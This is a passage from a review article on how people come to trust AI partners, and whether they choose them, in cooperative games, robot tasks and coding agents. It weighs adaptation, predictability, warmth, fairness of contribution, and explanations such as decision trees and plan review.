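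Suppose t is 0.6. Someone who leans towards the recommended action (q = 0.8) follows the advice 92% of the time, and someone who leans against it (q = 0.2) follows it 68% of the time. The agent therefore learns little about what the person wants when they accept. It learns more when they refuse, because the second person refuses four times as often as the first.

Each student completed one mission with each of three versions of the agent. One assumed that the student shared its priorities. Another learned the student's priorities and used them to predict the student's behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own priorities. The third learned the student's priorities and adopted them.

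On a questionnaire after each mission, students reported significantly more trust in the third version than in either of the others. They also followed its recommendations more often. In their ratings during the missions, the third version's lead over the one that learned but kept its own priorities was not significant. Still, the comparison between those two versions is the most informative, because both estimated what the person wanted but only the third acted on it.

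Twelve students is a very small sample, and people will tend to agree with an adviser that shares their priorities. The results also cover only trust and agreement, not how well the missions went. But unlike the voice assistant, the agent probably became easier to predict as it adapted, because a student could foresee its advice by asking what they would do themselves. That difference may matter, though Bhat and colleagues didn't measure predictability.

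### A robot that leads willing partners and gives way to others

A partner that always follows the person's wishes will also carry out their mistakes. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) designed a robot arm that tries to change the person's mind only while this seems likely to work. The person uses a joystick to direct the arm towards one of two bottles, while the robot calculates that the other is the better choice.

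The robot estimates which bottle the person is aiming for and how adaptable they are. Adaptability, α, is the probability that a person who sees the robot heading for the other bottle will switch to it. The robot considers five possible values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose it starts by treating them as equally likely, and the person clearly refuses to switch. Someone with adaptability α refuses with probability 1 − α, so the probabilities of the five values become 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0. The refusal halves the robot's average estimate of α, from 0.5 to 0.25.

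Whether the robot keeps insisting depends on how many points it stands to gain. In the experiment, it received 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other, and lost 0.32 for each step on which it and the person disagreed. If the person switches with probability α at each step, the disagreement lasts 1/α steps on average. In this simplified version, insisting gains one point but loses an average of 0.32/α, so it raises the robot's expected score only if α is above 0.32.

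The penalty is needed because only the robot moves the arm, so without a penalty the robot would do best to ignore the joystick. When a person and a robot carry a table together, neither can move it while the other pushes the opposite way, so the robot has a reason to give way to a stubborn partner even without a penalty.

In the experiment, 51 people each chose the bottle they wanted first, and the researchers then made the other one worth more. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots. One always went for the better bottle, one always helped the person reach their own choice, and one used mutual adaptation, the method just described. With mutual adaptation, 9 of 16 people reached the better bottle on their last attempt. With the robot that always helped, 15 of 17 kept their original choice throughout.

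The robot that never gave way scored highest by design, but people trusted it least. They trusted the mutually adaptive robot significantly more, rating it 3.94 out of 5 on average, and not significantly less than the robot that always helped. The robot that never gave way must have been easy to predict after the first attempt, so predictability alone was not enough to make people trust it much.

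However, the researchers told people with either adaptive robot that it had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't mention warning people with the stubborn robot, who needed it most, so surprise may account for some of the lost trust. With only 16 or 17 people in each adaptive group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in trust between those two groups.

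*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern in experiments on carrying objects together and on social navigation. Teams did better when the person and robot adapted to each other than when the robot only followed, and people trusted the robot about equally in both cases.

### Agents that work out a partner's style

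The robot arm only had to distinguish between two goals. Overcooked players can differ in many more ways, and some recent agents try to recognise a partner's style during play.

*TALENTS* is one such agent, introduced in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025). The researchers first trained a network on recordings of many AI cooks, so that cooks who played alike ended up close together in its internal map of styles. They divided this map into clusters and trained TALENTS with partners from each one. With a new partner, TALENTS uses every cluster to predict the partner's next move and gives more weight to the clusters that predict well. It then redistributes a small share, s, of the total weight equally among all K clusters:

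new weight = (1 − s) × updated weight + s/K.

With four clusters and a share of 0.1, no cluster's weight can fall below 0.025, so the weight of a style that the agent had almost ruled out can recover quickly if the partner changes approach. When the researchers swapped one AI partner for another halfway through a round, a version without this redistribution failed to adjust and earned less afterwards.

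In a test with 119 people, teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of two other agents. People also reported better fluency and more trust with TALENTS than with one of them, an ordinary agent trained with a varied population. The researchers report no significant difference in either rating between TALENTS and the other agent, GAMMA, which also trained with partners generated by a network but doesn't sort its current partner into a cluster. So TALENTS may owe its better ratings as much to training as to adaptation during play.

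CooT, the agent in *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), also remembers earlier rounds. It uses recordings of its last five rounds with a partner to predict what an agent trained specially for that partner would do next. Its behaviour changes as new recordings replace old ones, although its network stays the same. Thirty-six people played eight rounds in a row with CooT and with each of three other agents, without knowing which was which.

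| Agent | Team score | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Chosen as best partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 people |
| MEP (trained with a varied population) | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| BC (imitates other agents' play) | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP (trained with partners that have hidden preferences) | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

Half of the participants chose CooT, but it also had the highest score, so they may have chosen it more for the score than for its adaptation. People rated MEP almost as adaptive as CooT, yet fewer than half as many chose it.

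One participant called CooT, which adapts to its partner, "more predictable" and wrote that BC moved "with less pattern". BC doesn't adapt and chooses each move only from the current state of the kitchen. This is one comment, but it shows that a person can find an adaptive agent easier to predict than a fixed one.

### Feeling understood without scoring more

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to separating adaptation from score. In the study, 68 people made burgers in a shared kitchen with an agent that combined written rules with GPT-4o mini, a small language model. Everyone played three games with an adaptive version of the agent and three with a version that lacked one component. About six times a game, this component had the language model write a short description of the person's habits and suggest how the agent should adjust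 to them. For example, if the person tended to prepare ingredients, the suggestion might be for the agent to concentrate on serving.

The adaptive component raised the average score from 115.5 to 136 when the agent's partner was an AI, but made no significant difference when the partner was a person. Among people who couldn't exchange messages with the agent, for instance, the average best score was 180.8 with the component and 177.2 without it. But people agreed more strongly that the adaptive agent understood them, by about a third of a standard deviation, and slightly more strongly that they understood the agent.

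So people can notice and value adaptation that doesn't earn them more points, although feeling understood isn't quite the same as preferring a partner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also asked people which version they preferred, but mainly report how the answers related to the score, and none of those relationships was significant.

Participants said they judged the agent mostly by what it did. They felt understood when it complemented their work instead of duplicating it, and they tried to understand it by looking for logical or consistent behaviour. Messaging helped less. Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, and teams with two-way communication had the lowest scores.

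### Which conditions have researchers tested?

Whether the agent acts on the person's wishes is the only likely condition that has been tested fairly directly. Bhat and colleagues varied this between their two learning agents. But an agent can sometimes steer people away from their first choice without losing much trust, provided it gives way when they resist, as the robot arm did.

It also matters whether the agent behaves as people expect. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu, 2024) studied chatbots that answered questions about business travel. Some users expected an immediate answer, while others expected the chatbot to ask about their situation first. An adaptive chatbot chose between these approaches based on the user's wording. Its users found what they needed in 77% of conversations, compared with 57% for a chatbot that always answered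 at once and 44% for one that went through every question. Average trust was also highest for the adaptive chatbot, but not significantly so. Only 63 people took part, and each used one chatbot.

That chatbot never announced that it was adapting, so adaptation can evidently help without being pointed out. It is still unclear whether people like adaptation more when they can see it, because none of these researchers showed the same adaptation to some people and hid it from others. People's impressions are an unreliable guide to whether a partner is adapting. In the CooT study, three comments credited BC with adapting, which it cannot do, while another participant complained that CooT "refused to adapt to my strategy".

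The idea that people need time to learn an adaptive agent's pattern is also conjecture. Edwards and colleagues suggest that their participants might have liked the adaptive assistant more with longer exposure, but they didn't vary the exposure, and the 12 videos of about 20 seconds each totaled only about four minutes. Of the participants who spent eight rounds with CooT, some wrote that it cooperated better as time went on, and one wrote that it became more confusing.

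Practising together seems to help. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues found that "cross-training", in which a person and a robot swap roles in a virtual rehearsal, improved both teamwork and trust. But the swap also let the robot learn how the person wanted its job done, so the gain can't be attributed to the person's learning alone.

The evidence is thinnest on whether adaptation annoys people by disrupting a routine they rely on. Vanderlyn and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adaptation that clashed with users' expectations damaged the partnership. One participant in the CooT study wrote that they had developed a good strategy with their partner until it "starts to violate the strategy". That partner was MEP, which the researchers treated as non-adaptive, so the comment shows that a broken routine bothers people but not that adaptation breaks routines.

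Adaptation could plausibly have this effect because people adjust too. CooT did worse with AI partners when it kept seven rounds in memory instead of five, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the older rounds had become misleading. A person who changes their habits to suit the agent also makes its records out of date, so the agent may respond to a habit the person has just dropped.

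## What else makes people reject a high-scoring partner?

People can reject a partner even when it is easy to predict, for instance because it keeps taking the job they were about to do. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, compared five AI partners that differed mainly in how much they took the person into account. The one that ignored the person helped the team score about as much as any of the others, but few people chose it.

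### A partner that takes your targets

In the game, targets drift in straight lines across a round arena. Players click on a target, and their avatar takes the best route to intercept it. Each target is worth between 0 and 15 points, with low values more common, and it disappears when either player catches it or when it leaves the arena. The screen shows the person's score, the AI's score and their sum, the team score. One condition has at most five targets at a time, so the players could easily chase the same one, while the other has up to 15.

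All five agents used the same planning algorithm, written by the researchers. It compared every sequence of up to three catches and chose the most valuable, giving less weight to later catches because better targets might appear in the meantime. The table shows how each agent treated the person and how often people chose it over another agent.

| Agent | How it treated the person | Chosen with few targets | Chosen with many targets |
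|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Took no account of which target they were chasing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Left them their target and any others on their path | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also kept to the half of the arena they weren't in | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but paused between targets for about as long as they did | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

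The 287 participants each played a three-minute round with each of two agents, rated them side by side on eight statements and chose the one they preferred to play with. They then did the same in the other condition, where the agents had new colours and names, so most people probably thought the agents were new partners. About 115 people met each agent, so small differences in the table, such as 67% against 65%, mean little.

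The Ignorant agent scored more points itself than any other agent, and people scored the fewest points when playing with it. With few targets, its teams had the highest average score, just ahead of Omit's. With many targets, Omit's teams scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. So with few targets, people on average preferred agents whose teams scored less, which none of the Overcooked studies found. However, they gave up nothing by doing so, because they received a flat $5 whatever they scored and didn't go on to play with the agent they had chosen.

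### Why predictability can't be the whole explanation

A marker in each player's colour showed that player's target, so people could always see where the AI was heading. The researchers also made all five agents keep to their plan unless a new one was worth at least 20% more. In pilot tests, people had found the agents erratic with a lower threshold and rigid with a higher one.

Perhaps as a result, ratings of "I understood the bot's intentions" did not differ between the agents. People evidently had strong preferences even among partners whose intentions they thought they understood equally well.

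In the target game, the agents people preferred were also the more responsive ones. They rejected the Ignorant agent, which planned the same way whatever the person clicked on, while the other four revised their options with every click. Mayer and colleagues cite the 2021 Hanabi study as evidence that people prefer "non-adaptive, rule-based agents", but neither agent in that study updated its policy during play. A liking for written rules can't explain the choices in the target game either, because all five agents there followed written rules.

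Understanding a partner can still matter. With many targets, people who felt they understood one agent's intentions better than the other's were somewhat more likely to choose that agent. Also, the statement they responded to was about intentions, and nobody had to predict what an agent would do after its current target.

### Stolen targets and unequal scores

To find out what lay behind the choices, Mayer and colleagues used a standard model of paired choices. It gives each agent a utility U, a number for how attractive it is, and assumes that

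log(P(X) / P(Y)) = U<sub>X</sub> − U<sub>Y</sub>,

where P(X) is the probability that a person chooses agent X over agent Y. With few targets, for example, 82% of people who met both Omit and Ignorant chose Omit. The odds were 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4.6 is about 1.5, so Omit's utility was 1.5 higher. Two agents with equal utilities would each get half the choices.

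The researchers then treated utility as a weighted sum of an agent's features and estimated the weights. They started with features measured during play: the person's score, the AI's score, the gap between them, how often the players' paths crossed, and how often the AI stole a target by catching one the person had been pursuing first.

Steals mattered most when targets were scarce. Their estimated weight in that condition was −0.745, so an agent one unit higher than its rival on this measure, and otherwise equal, would be chosen about 32% of the time instead of 50%. With many targets, the evidence for an effect was inconclusive. One participant praised a bot that "would get out of the way and let me grab the target". Another felt their less considerate partner was competing against them.

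A gap between the person's score and the AI's made people less likely to choose an agent in both conditions, though the evidence was much stronger with many targets. People also seemed to mind falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. Mayer and colleagues call this inequality aversion and suggest people want a partner that lets them contribute meaningfully.

Other research makes that plausible. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* argues that to feel part of a team, people must experience themselves as active members of it, and that the AI's contribution alone isn't enough. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, Overcooked players gradually took over more of the deliveries without raising the score. They may have wanted a more active role.

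But the results for the Delay agent cast some doubt on whether people wanted equal scores. Delay was the same as Omit except that it slowed down to the person's pace, which the researchers intended to narrow the gap between them. If equality were the main attraction, people should have liked Delay at least as much as Omit, but 77% chose Omit over Delay with few targets and 65% with many. Fewer than 30 people compared any pair of agents, so the 65% could be chance, but the 77% probably isn't. Perhaps people wanted a worthwhile share of the work but didn't want to watch a capable partner wait.

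Leaving the best work to the person was not always enough either. Bottom-Feeder was popular when targets were scarce, since somebody had to catch the low-value ones. When there were plenty of better targets, going for the low-value ones looked foolish. People then rated Bottom-Feeder the least competent of the five agents, and its share of choices fell from 67% to 44%. Even so, 71% of those who compared it in that condition with the Ignorant agent, which looked more competent but took their targets, preferred Bottom-Feeder.

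Mayer and colleagues' statistics don't establish whether either player's score drove people's preferences, although the researchers conclude that neither did. Their Bayes factors measure how strongly the data favour an effect over no effect. By their own standard, a value below one third is evidence against an effect, but the values for the two scores were between about 0.8 and 1.4, which is close to no evidence either way. The scores may also explain little in a model that already includes steals and the score gap, because a stolen target takes points from the person, gives them to the AI and usually widens the gap.

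### Why the ratings predicted choices so well

The researchers also built a model from the eight ratings and tested both models on choices they had held back. The measurements from play predicted 62% of choices correctly in each condition, compared with 50% for guessing. The ratings predicted 84% correctly with few targets and 81% with many.

Ratings given just before a choice are bound to predict it well. People rated both agents side by side in a questionnaire and chose between them on the next screen, so anyone who already had a favourite could have rated it higher on everything. When there were many targets, the strongest predictor was "The bot was fun to play with", which is nearly the same as asking which bot the person would rather play with.

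So the fact that the ratings predicted choices better than the measurements did doesn't show that impressions matter more than events in the game. Using one group's average ratings of each agent to predict another group's choices would be more informative. The five measurements also cover only a small part of what people could have noticed. They don't include, for example, how often an agent turned away from a target because the person wanted it.

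### Warmth and competence

Social psychologists have found that people quickly judge others on warmth, which is whether someone's goals seem to fit with one's own, and competence, which is how well that person can achieve those goals. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) tested whether these judgements predict which AI partners people prefer.

Their game, Coins, is only partly cooperative. Two players of different colours collect coins of either colour in a small room. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Both do best overall if they take only their own colour, though each can gain by taking every coin. There is no team score, so a partner can do well at the person's expense.

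The researchers trained learned agents to maximise

own points × cos θ + partner's points × sin θ.

The selfish agent (θ = 0°) was rewarded only for its own points, while the prosocial agent (θ = 45°) was rewarded equally for both players' points. Taking the partner's coin gave the selfish agent a reward of 1 but gave the prosocial agent 0.71 × (1 − 2) = −0.71, so the prosocial agent learned to leave it. The researchers also made a version of each agent with about half of its moves replaced by random ones. As they expected, people found the prosocial agents warmer and the agents without random moves more competent.

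In the first experiment, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds with these four agents and earned 10 cents a point. After each round they rated their partner's warmth and competence, and after every second round they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Their own scores accounted for about 36% of the variation in these preferences, and their ratings of warmth and competence for about 44%. When they rated one partner a point warmer than the other, the odds that they preferred it were 2.23 times as high.

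Seeming competent had the opposite effect. The odds of preferring a partner fell by 22% for each point by which people rated it more competent than its rival. McKee and colleagues had not expected this, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 99 people, in which they raised payoffs by 2 points so that nobody could lose points.

The game of Coins itself may partly explain why people preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one, since a clumsy selfish agent takes fewer coins. In a game with one shared score, a partner's incompetence lowers the person's score too, so there is little reason to expect the same result.

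In the third experiment, 301 people each played one round with an agent, rated it, and then chose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. Each extra point of warmth again roughly doubled the odds of staying with the agent, while competence had no significant relationship with the choice. The ratings predicted the choice better than the person's score did.

The comparison with score is a little unfair. The screen showed only the three most recent coins collected and never a running total, so people may have had only a rough idea of how many points they had earned with each partner. As in the target game, they also rated the agents before making their choices.

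Still, the researchers had set how selfish the agents were, so the preference for the prosocial agents must have come from how those agents behaved. People probably liked them partly because they left more coins. But ratings of warmth predicted preferences even after the researchers adjusted for score, and the comments suggest that people took the behaviour personally. One participant wrote of an agent that took their coins, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character". Some who played with prosocial agents felt guilty about taking advantage of them.

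### Showing what the agent intends

In the target game, the markers showed people what every agent was about to do. *Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023) compared people who got such information with people who didn't. Sixty people played Overcooked with the same planning agent, which followed a written algorithm. For half of them, the screen also showed the agent's intentions, from its overall goal down to its next movement. Everyone played 50 rounds of 50 seconds and then answered a questionnaire.

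People who could see the agent's intentions reported more trust in it (p = 0.028), though their teams' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.370). They also pressed fewer keys but performed about as many useful actions, such as picking up ingredients and delivering soup, which suggests that they wasted less effort.

The evidence is fairly weak. Le Guillou and colleagues compared four questionnaire scales, and the difference in trust would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing that many. They never varied the agent's skill, so they can't tell whether communication matters more than performance, despite their paper's subtitle, *Communication Trumps Performance*. Each person also met only one version of the agent and did not get to choose a partner.

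Participants who saw the agent's intentions credited it with a larger part in the team's success, and across all participants, those who gave the agent more credit also tended to trust it more. This seems to conflict with the idea that people dislike a partner that does a lot. People may be happy for an AI to contribute as long as it doesn't take over what they were trying to do. It may also matter that Overcooked has no separate scores to show people that they are falling behind.

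### Which explanations fit the 2021 Hanabi result?

Some of these reasons can't apply to SmartBot and Other-Play. Hanabi has only a team score, so neither player can fall behind the other or gain points selfishly. The players take turns and play from their own hands, so an agent can't take the card a person was about to play. Neither agent had settings for participants to choose, so control over settings can't explain the preference either.

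Being ignored could explain much of the rejection. When a partner in the target game disregarded the person's intentions, the person lost a target. When a Hanabi partner doesn't act on a hint, the person has wasted a turn and a hint token. In the target game, people were more likely to choose an agent they felt understood their intentions, and the Hanabi experts rated Other-Play especially low on this. If the experts also saw it as cold or uncooperative, Siu and colleagues could not have detected that, because they did not ask about warmth.

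Participants may also have felt that their own contribution was wasted. One said of working with Other-Play, "At this point, I don't know what the point is", but there is no direct evidence that this feeling was common. The questionnaire included a question about whether the agent was contributing to the team's success, and the answers did not differ significantly between SmartBot and Other-Play. Participants were not asked whether they felt useful themselves.

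Perceived competence is another candidate, despite the results from Coins, because visible blunders could have made Other-Play seem the worse player.

People may also reject a high-scoring partner because its intentions are hard to read. The target game can't rule this out because it showed people every agent's next target in the same way. A new Hanabi experiment could similarly display what each agent meant by its hints. If people still preferred SmartBot, the more likely reasons would be that Other-Play ignored the players' hints or seemed to play badly.

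## Does it help to see how the AI decides?

A person can learn to predict a partner without knowing why it acts as it does. Knowing the reasons could still help in a new situation, when past experience doesn't show what the partner will do. It could also take up attention, or make a poor partner look competent.

People who work with an AI form a mental model of it, a picture of what it does, why, and when it goes wrong. Designers can make this picture more accurate by keeping the AI's behaviour simple enough for people to learn from experience, or by explaining complicated behaviour.

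### An AI whose mistakes follow a rule

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how the pattern of an AI's mistakes affects people who rely on it. Online workers inspected objects of various shapes, colours and sizes on a simulated assembly line, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Workers who accepted the recommendation gained 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so workers could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

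In the simplest versions, Marvin was wrong about every object with one combination of two features, such as small circles, and right about everything else. In others, it was wrong about two such combinations, for example red squares and small circles, or made its mistakes partly at random. The researchers hired 25 workers for each version and left out the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying.

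The pattern of Marvin's mistakes matters even when its accuracy stays the same. As an invented example, suppose Marvin is wrong about 15 objects in 100. If all 15 are small circles, a worker who knows this accepts the other 85 recommendations and earns 85 × 4 = 340 cents. If the mistakes are scattered at random, a worker who accepts everything earns 85 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 100 cents.

Workers earned more when Marvin's mistakes involved one combination of features instead of two, and less when the objects had more features to keep track of. When Marvin was wrong only about objects that fitted the rule for its mistakes, the share of workers who made the best choice rose during the game and reached 100%, even if Marvin sometimes got those objects right. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, the share stayed close to 50%.

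The payments may explain part of that last result. In cases outside the rule, accepting Marvin's advice now earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average. A cautious worker who had learned the rule perfectly could still have preferred the compute button.

Nobody told the workers why Marvin made mistakes. Like the players who allowed for a constant aiming error in the missile game, they benefited from a pattern they found themselves, but finding it took time. One worker learned to reject Marvin's advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and made another mistake on a red one before realising that colour didn't matter. An explanation could have prevented those losses.

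*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports that, among people who played online with an AI partner, those who won more often had better estimates of its abilities. Knowing its abilities may have helped them win, but winning may equally have taught them about the AI.

### Explaining a robot to its partner

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) gave people explanations in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building. A simulated robot collected wood and stone and made tools, following small decision trees the researchers had written. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, with an action at the end of each branch.

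In the first of two experiments, 48 people watched three episodes of about ten minutes each. One had no explanation, one showed a short phrase giving the robot's current action, such as "Mine Cobblestone", and one showed the whole tree with its active branch highlighted. Every two minutes the researchers paused the game and asked questions. Both explanations helped people understand how the robot made decisions, and the tree helped more. Only the tree significantly improved their answers about what the robot would do next or in a different situation.

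Nagy (2021), in *Influence of shared information on predictability in human-agent teams*, tested prediction directly, which most of the game studies did not. The study found no significant gain in predictability from adding explanations, but it used a simple task and a small sample.

The second experiment tested whether explanations helped people work with the robot. Thirty people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the same house three times, as fast as they could, with the robot supplying materials. Each time, they saw a different kind of explanation, or none. They thought they were working with three different robots, but it was the same one each time.

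The researchers divided participants into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the full tree didn't help them. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the screen showed both how the robot chose its own actions and how it guessed what they were doing.

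Paleja and colleagues suggest that the robot already behaved much as experts expected, so reading about it took more of their attention than it was worth. If so, explanations add little once a partner is predictable. But the researchers tested prediction on different people, so they couldn't check how well these experts could already predict the robot. The experts' slowdown was also barely statistically significant.

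People rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its tree, even though seeing it did not make the team faster. The ratings followed a similar pattern for experts and novices.

### Decision trees that people can edit

Readable agents can come from training as well as from written rules. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, used reinforcement learning to train decision trees for Overcooked. They started with trees of 256 branches, which are easier to train than small ones, and then removed every redundant or unreachable branch. This left two branches for one kitchen and three for the other, without changing the agent's behaviour.

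These trees were readable but not fully predictable. Each branch ended in a set of probabilities for different actions, so a person who had memorised the tree could still guess the AI's next action wrong. The researchers tried trees with one fixed action at the end of each branch, but these performed worse.

Fifty people, ten in each of five groups, played four rounds in each kitchen. One group could edit the agent's tree between rounds. Another saw a tree that the AI had tried to improve by training for five minutes on each player's recent play. A third saw a tree that never changed, and a fourth played with the same agent as the third without seeing its tree. The last group played with a neural network trained by Fictitious Co-Play, whose reasoning nobody could read.

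Seeing the unchanging tree did not measurably raise scores compared with playing with the same agent without seeing its tree. In the Optional Collaboration kitchen, where cooks can work separately but earn more for soups that mix onions and tomatoes, people who edited the tree scored higher than people who could only look at it. Editing did not significantly raise scores in Forced Coordination.

The unreadable network had the highest scores. It significantly outscored all four tree groups in Forced Coordination and all but the editable tree in Optional Collaboration. However, it had already been the stronger agent with simulated partners, averaging 403 points to the tree's 315 in Forced Coordination and 295 to 171 in Optional Collaboration. The comparison therefore shows the performance these researchers gave up to get a readable agent, but not how people would respond to a readable agent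 of equal skill.

People's ratings of their partners followed the scores only loosely. In Forced Coordination, people rated all five partners about equally, although the network scored much higher. In Optional Collaboration, they rated the network and the editable tree similarly, and both more positively than the hidden tree. With only ten people per group, the study could have missed sizeable differences. Still, McDonald and Gonzalez found something similar with behaviour settings. People enjoyed a partner more when they chose its settings, but not when they only saw them.

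Editing also takes some skill. In Optional Collaboration, people familiar with decision trees improved more from round to round. Usability ratings for the editor averaged 58 out of 100 and varied widely.

A language model could help write better trees. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an Overcooked agent that responds to its teammate using rules anyone can read. The agent uses one tree to infer what its teammate is doing and another to choose its own action. For instance, if the teammate has just picked up an onion and is still holding it, the agent infers that they are taking it to a pot.

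### Assistants that show their plans

Many assistants based on language models now write out a plan in ordinary language and wait for approval before they act. Unlike a decision tree, the plan covers only the task at hand. Developers use this step to supervise software agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes how developers plan jointly with an agent to establish common ground, one of the requirements for teamwork that Klein and colleagues listed in 2004.

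In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether taking part in this process helps people judge an assistant. In a simulation, 248 people used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early language model, for six everyday tasks such as setting an alarm or exchanging currency. Some could edit its plan, some could correct its actions step by step, some could do both, and some could do neither. For each task, people said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if people trusted a plan that experts had given full marks or distrusted one with a lower mark.

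Neither kind of involvement significantly changed people's overall trust in the assistant or made that trust better calibrated. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan would have been right half the time. The four groups were right 50–51% of the time on average. On the tasks with flawed plans, only 3–27% of people had calibrated trust.

One of those tasks was to make two currency trades. The plan put both into a single step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it missed a trade. The unedited plan never led to the right result, yet at least 80% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

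The measure is less convincing for other tasks. A flawed plan for paying a credit card bill still led to the right result 78% of the time when the assistant worked alone, so trusting it wasn't foolish. A perfect plan for a trip to Japan did so only 6% of the time, because the assistant usually chose an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out. People therefore can't always tell from a sound plan how well the assistant will follow it.

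Editing the plans slightly improved the currency plan but made all three good plans worse, and average quality fell a little. Correcting the assistant's actions helped more with the Japan trip, raising the success rate from about 5% to 22%. Both editing and correcting made the work more demanding.

Everyone in that experiment saw a plan, so it can't show whether seeing one helps. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. In this Microsoft study, 24 people created or analysed spreadsheets with two versions of an AI agent. One started work at once, while the other asked questions and proposed a plan first.

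People preferred the planning version on almost every question about creativity and collaboration, but the finished spreadsheets had similar features. Only 10 of the 24 people asked for any change to the first plan, and two edited it directly, although 14 praised the ability to edit it. The agent's questions may have mattered more than the plan. People answered 88 of the 99, and afterwards needed fewer rounds of corrections.

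A clearer plan also increased trust in coding agents, which write and change software largely on their own. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) compared the standard planning modes of two such agents, Claude Code and Codex, with Waypoint, a system that lays out the plan in sections. Developers can comment on each section, question the agent's assumptions and add tests that the finished work must pass. Sixteen participants each planned one new feature with their agent's standard mode and another with Waypoint.

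| | Waypoint | Standard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the planning tool (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.25 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Minutes spent reviewing and revising | 18.0 | 8.2 |
| Participants' requests that the agent carried out | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |

Fifteen of the 16 participants said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a three-question quiz didn't differ significantly. The agents then carried out all 32 plans, and every result passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, as did 16 attempts made without a plan. But the tests were far from complete. One program passed them all even though the agent had stopped halfway and left out the planned changes to the website and mobile app.

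The extra trust may have been deserved, because agents carried out a larger share of participants' requests with Waypoint once those requests were in an approved plan. This comparison is rough, since the two sets of requests differed in size and kind. Participants never saw the resulting code, so they must have based their trust on the plan and the process of reviewing it.

### Can explanations raise trust without improving judgement?

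The main objection to explanations is that people may take them as a sign that the AI is competent. According to earlier research that Felder and colleagues cite, explanations make people accept more of an AI's recommendations, correct or not, while showing sources can help people tell which ones are correct. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment, also led by Bansal, in which people who saw explanations sometimes deferred to the AI instead of evaluating its suggestions.

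Marvin's payments can show when this matters. Suppose Marvin is right 80% of the time, and workers accept 70% of its correct recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. They earn, on average,

0.8 × 0.7 × 4 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 16 = 0.64 cents per object.

If an explanation makes them accept 90% of the correct recommendations but also 70% of the wrong ones, they trust Marvin more but still earn 0.64 cents. If they accept 90% of the correct ones and only 30% of the wrong ones, they earn 1.92 cents.

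But more trust can help even when judgement doesn't improve. If Marvin is right 95% of the time, the first explanation raises average earnings from 2.26 to 2.86 cents, because workers had been rejecting too much good advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2025 review that found such under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance. So whether it is harmful for an explanation to build only trust depends on how good the AI is and how much people trusted it before.

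Some explanations do improve people's actual understanding. The decision tree in the Minecraft study helped people answer factual questions about the robot. He et al. note that explanations have reduced over-reliance in some experiments and under-reliance in others, but not consistently.

An explanation also has to be read to improve people's judgement. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners before building Waypoint, and six described skimming plans or otherwise cutting their review short. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or check it later. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Even careful readers can struggle to understand a plan. In *Plover* (2026), which describes an agent that operates software through its screen, users had trouble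 accurately understanding the agent's plans before it carried them out.

Bansal and colleagues point out that an explanation may show how a system works without showing when it will fail, and that checking the explanation can take as long as doing the task. They suggest explaining the pattern of an AI's errors instead. For Marvin, one sentence saying that it is wrong about small circles would be enough.

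## What do scores and ratings each measure when they disagree?

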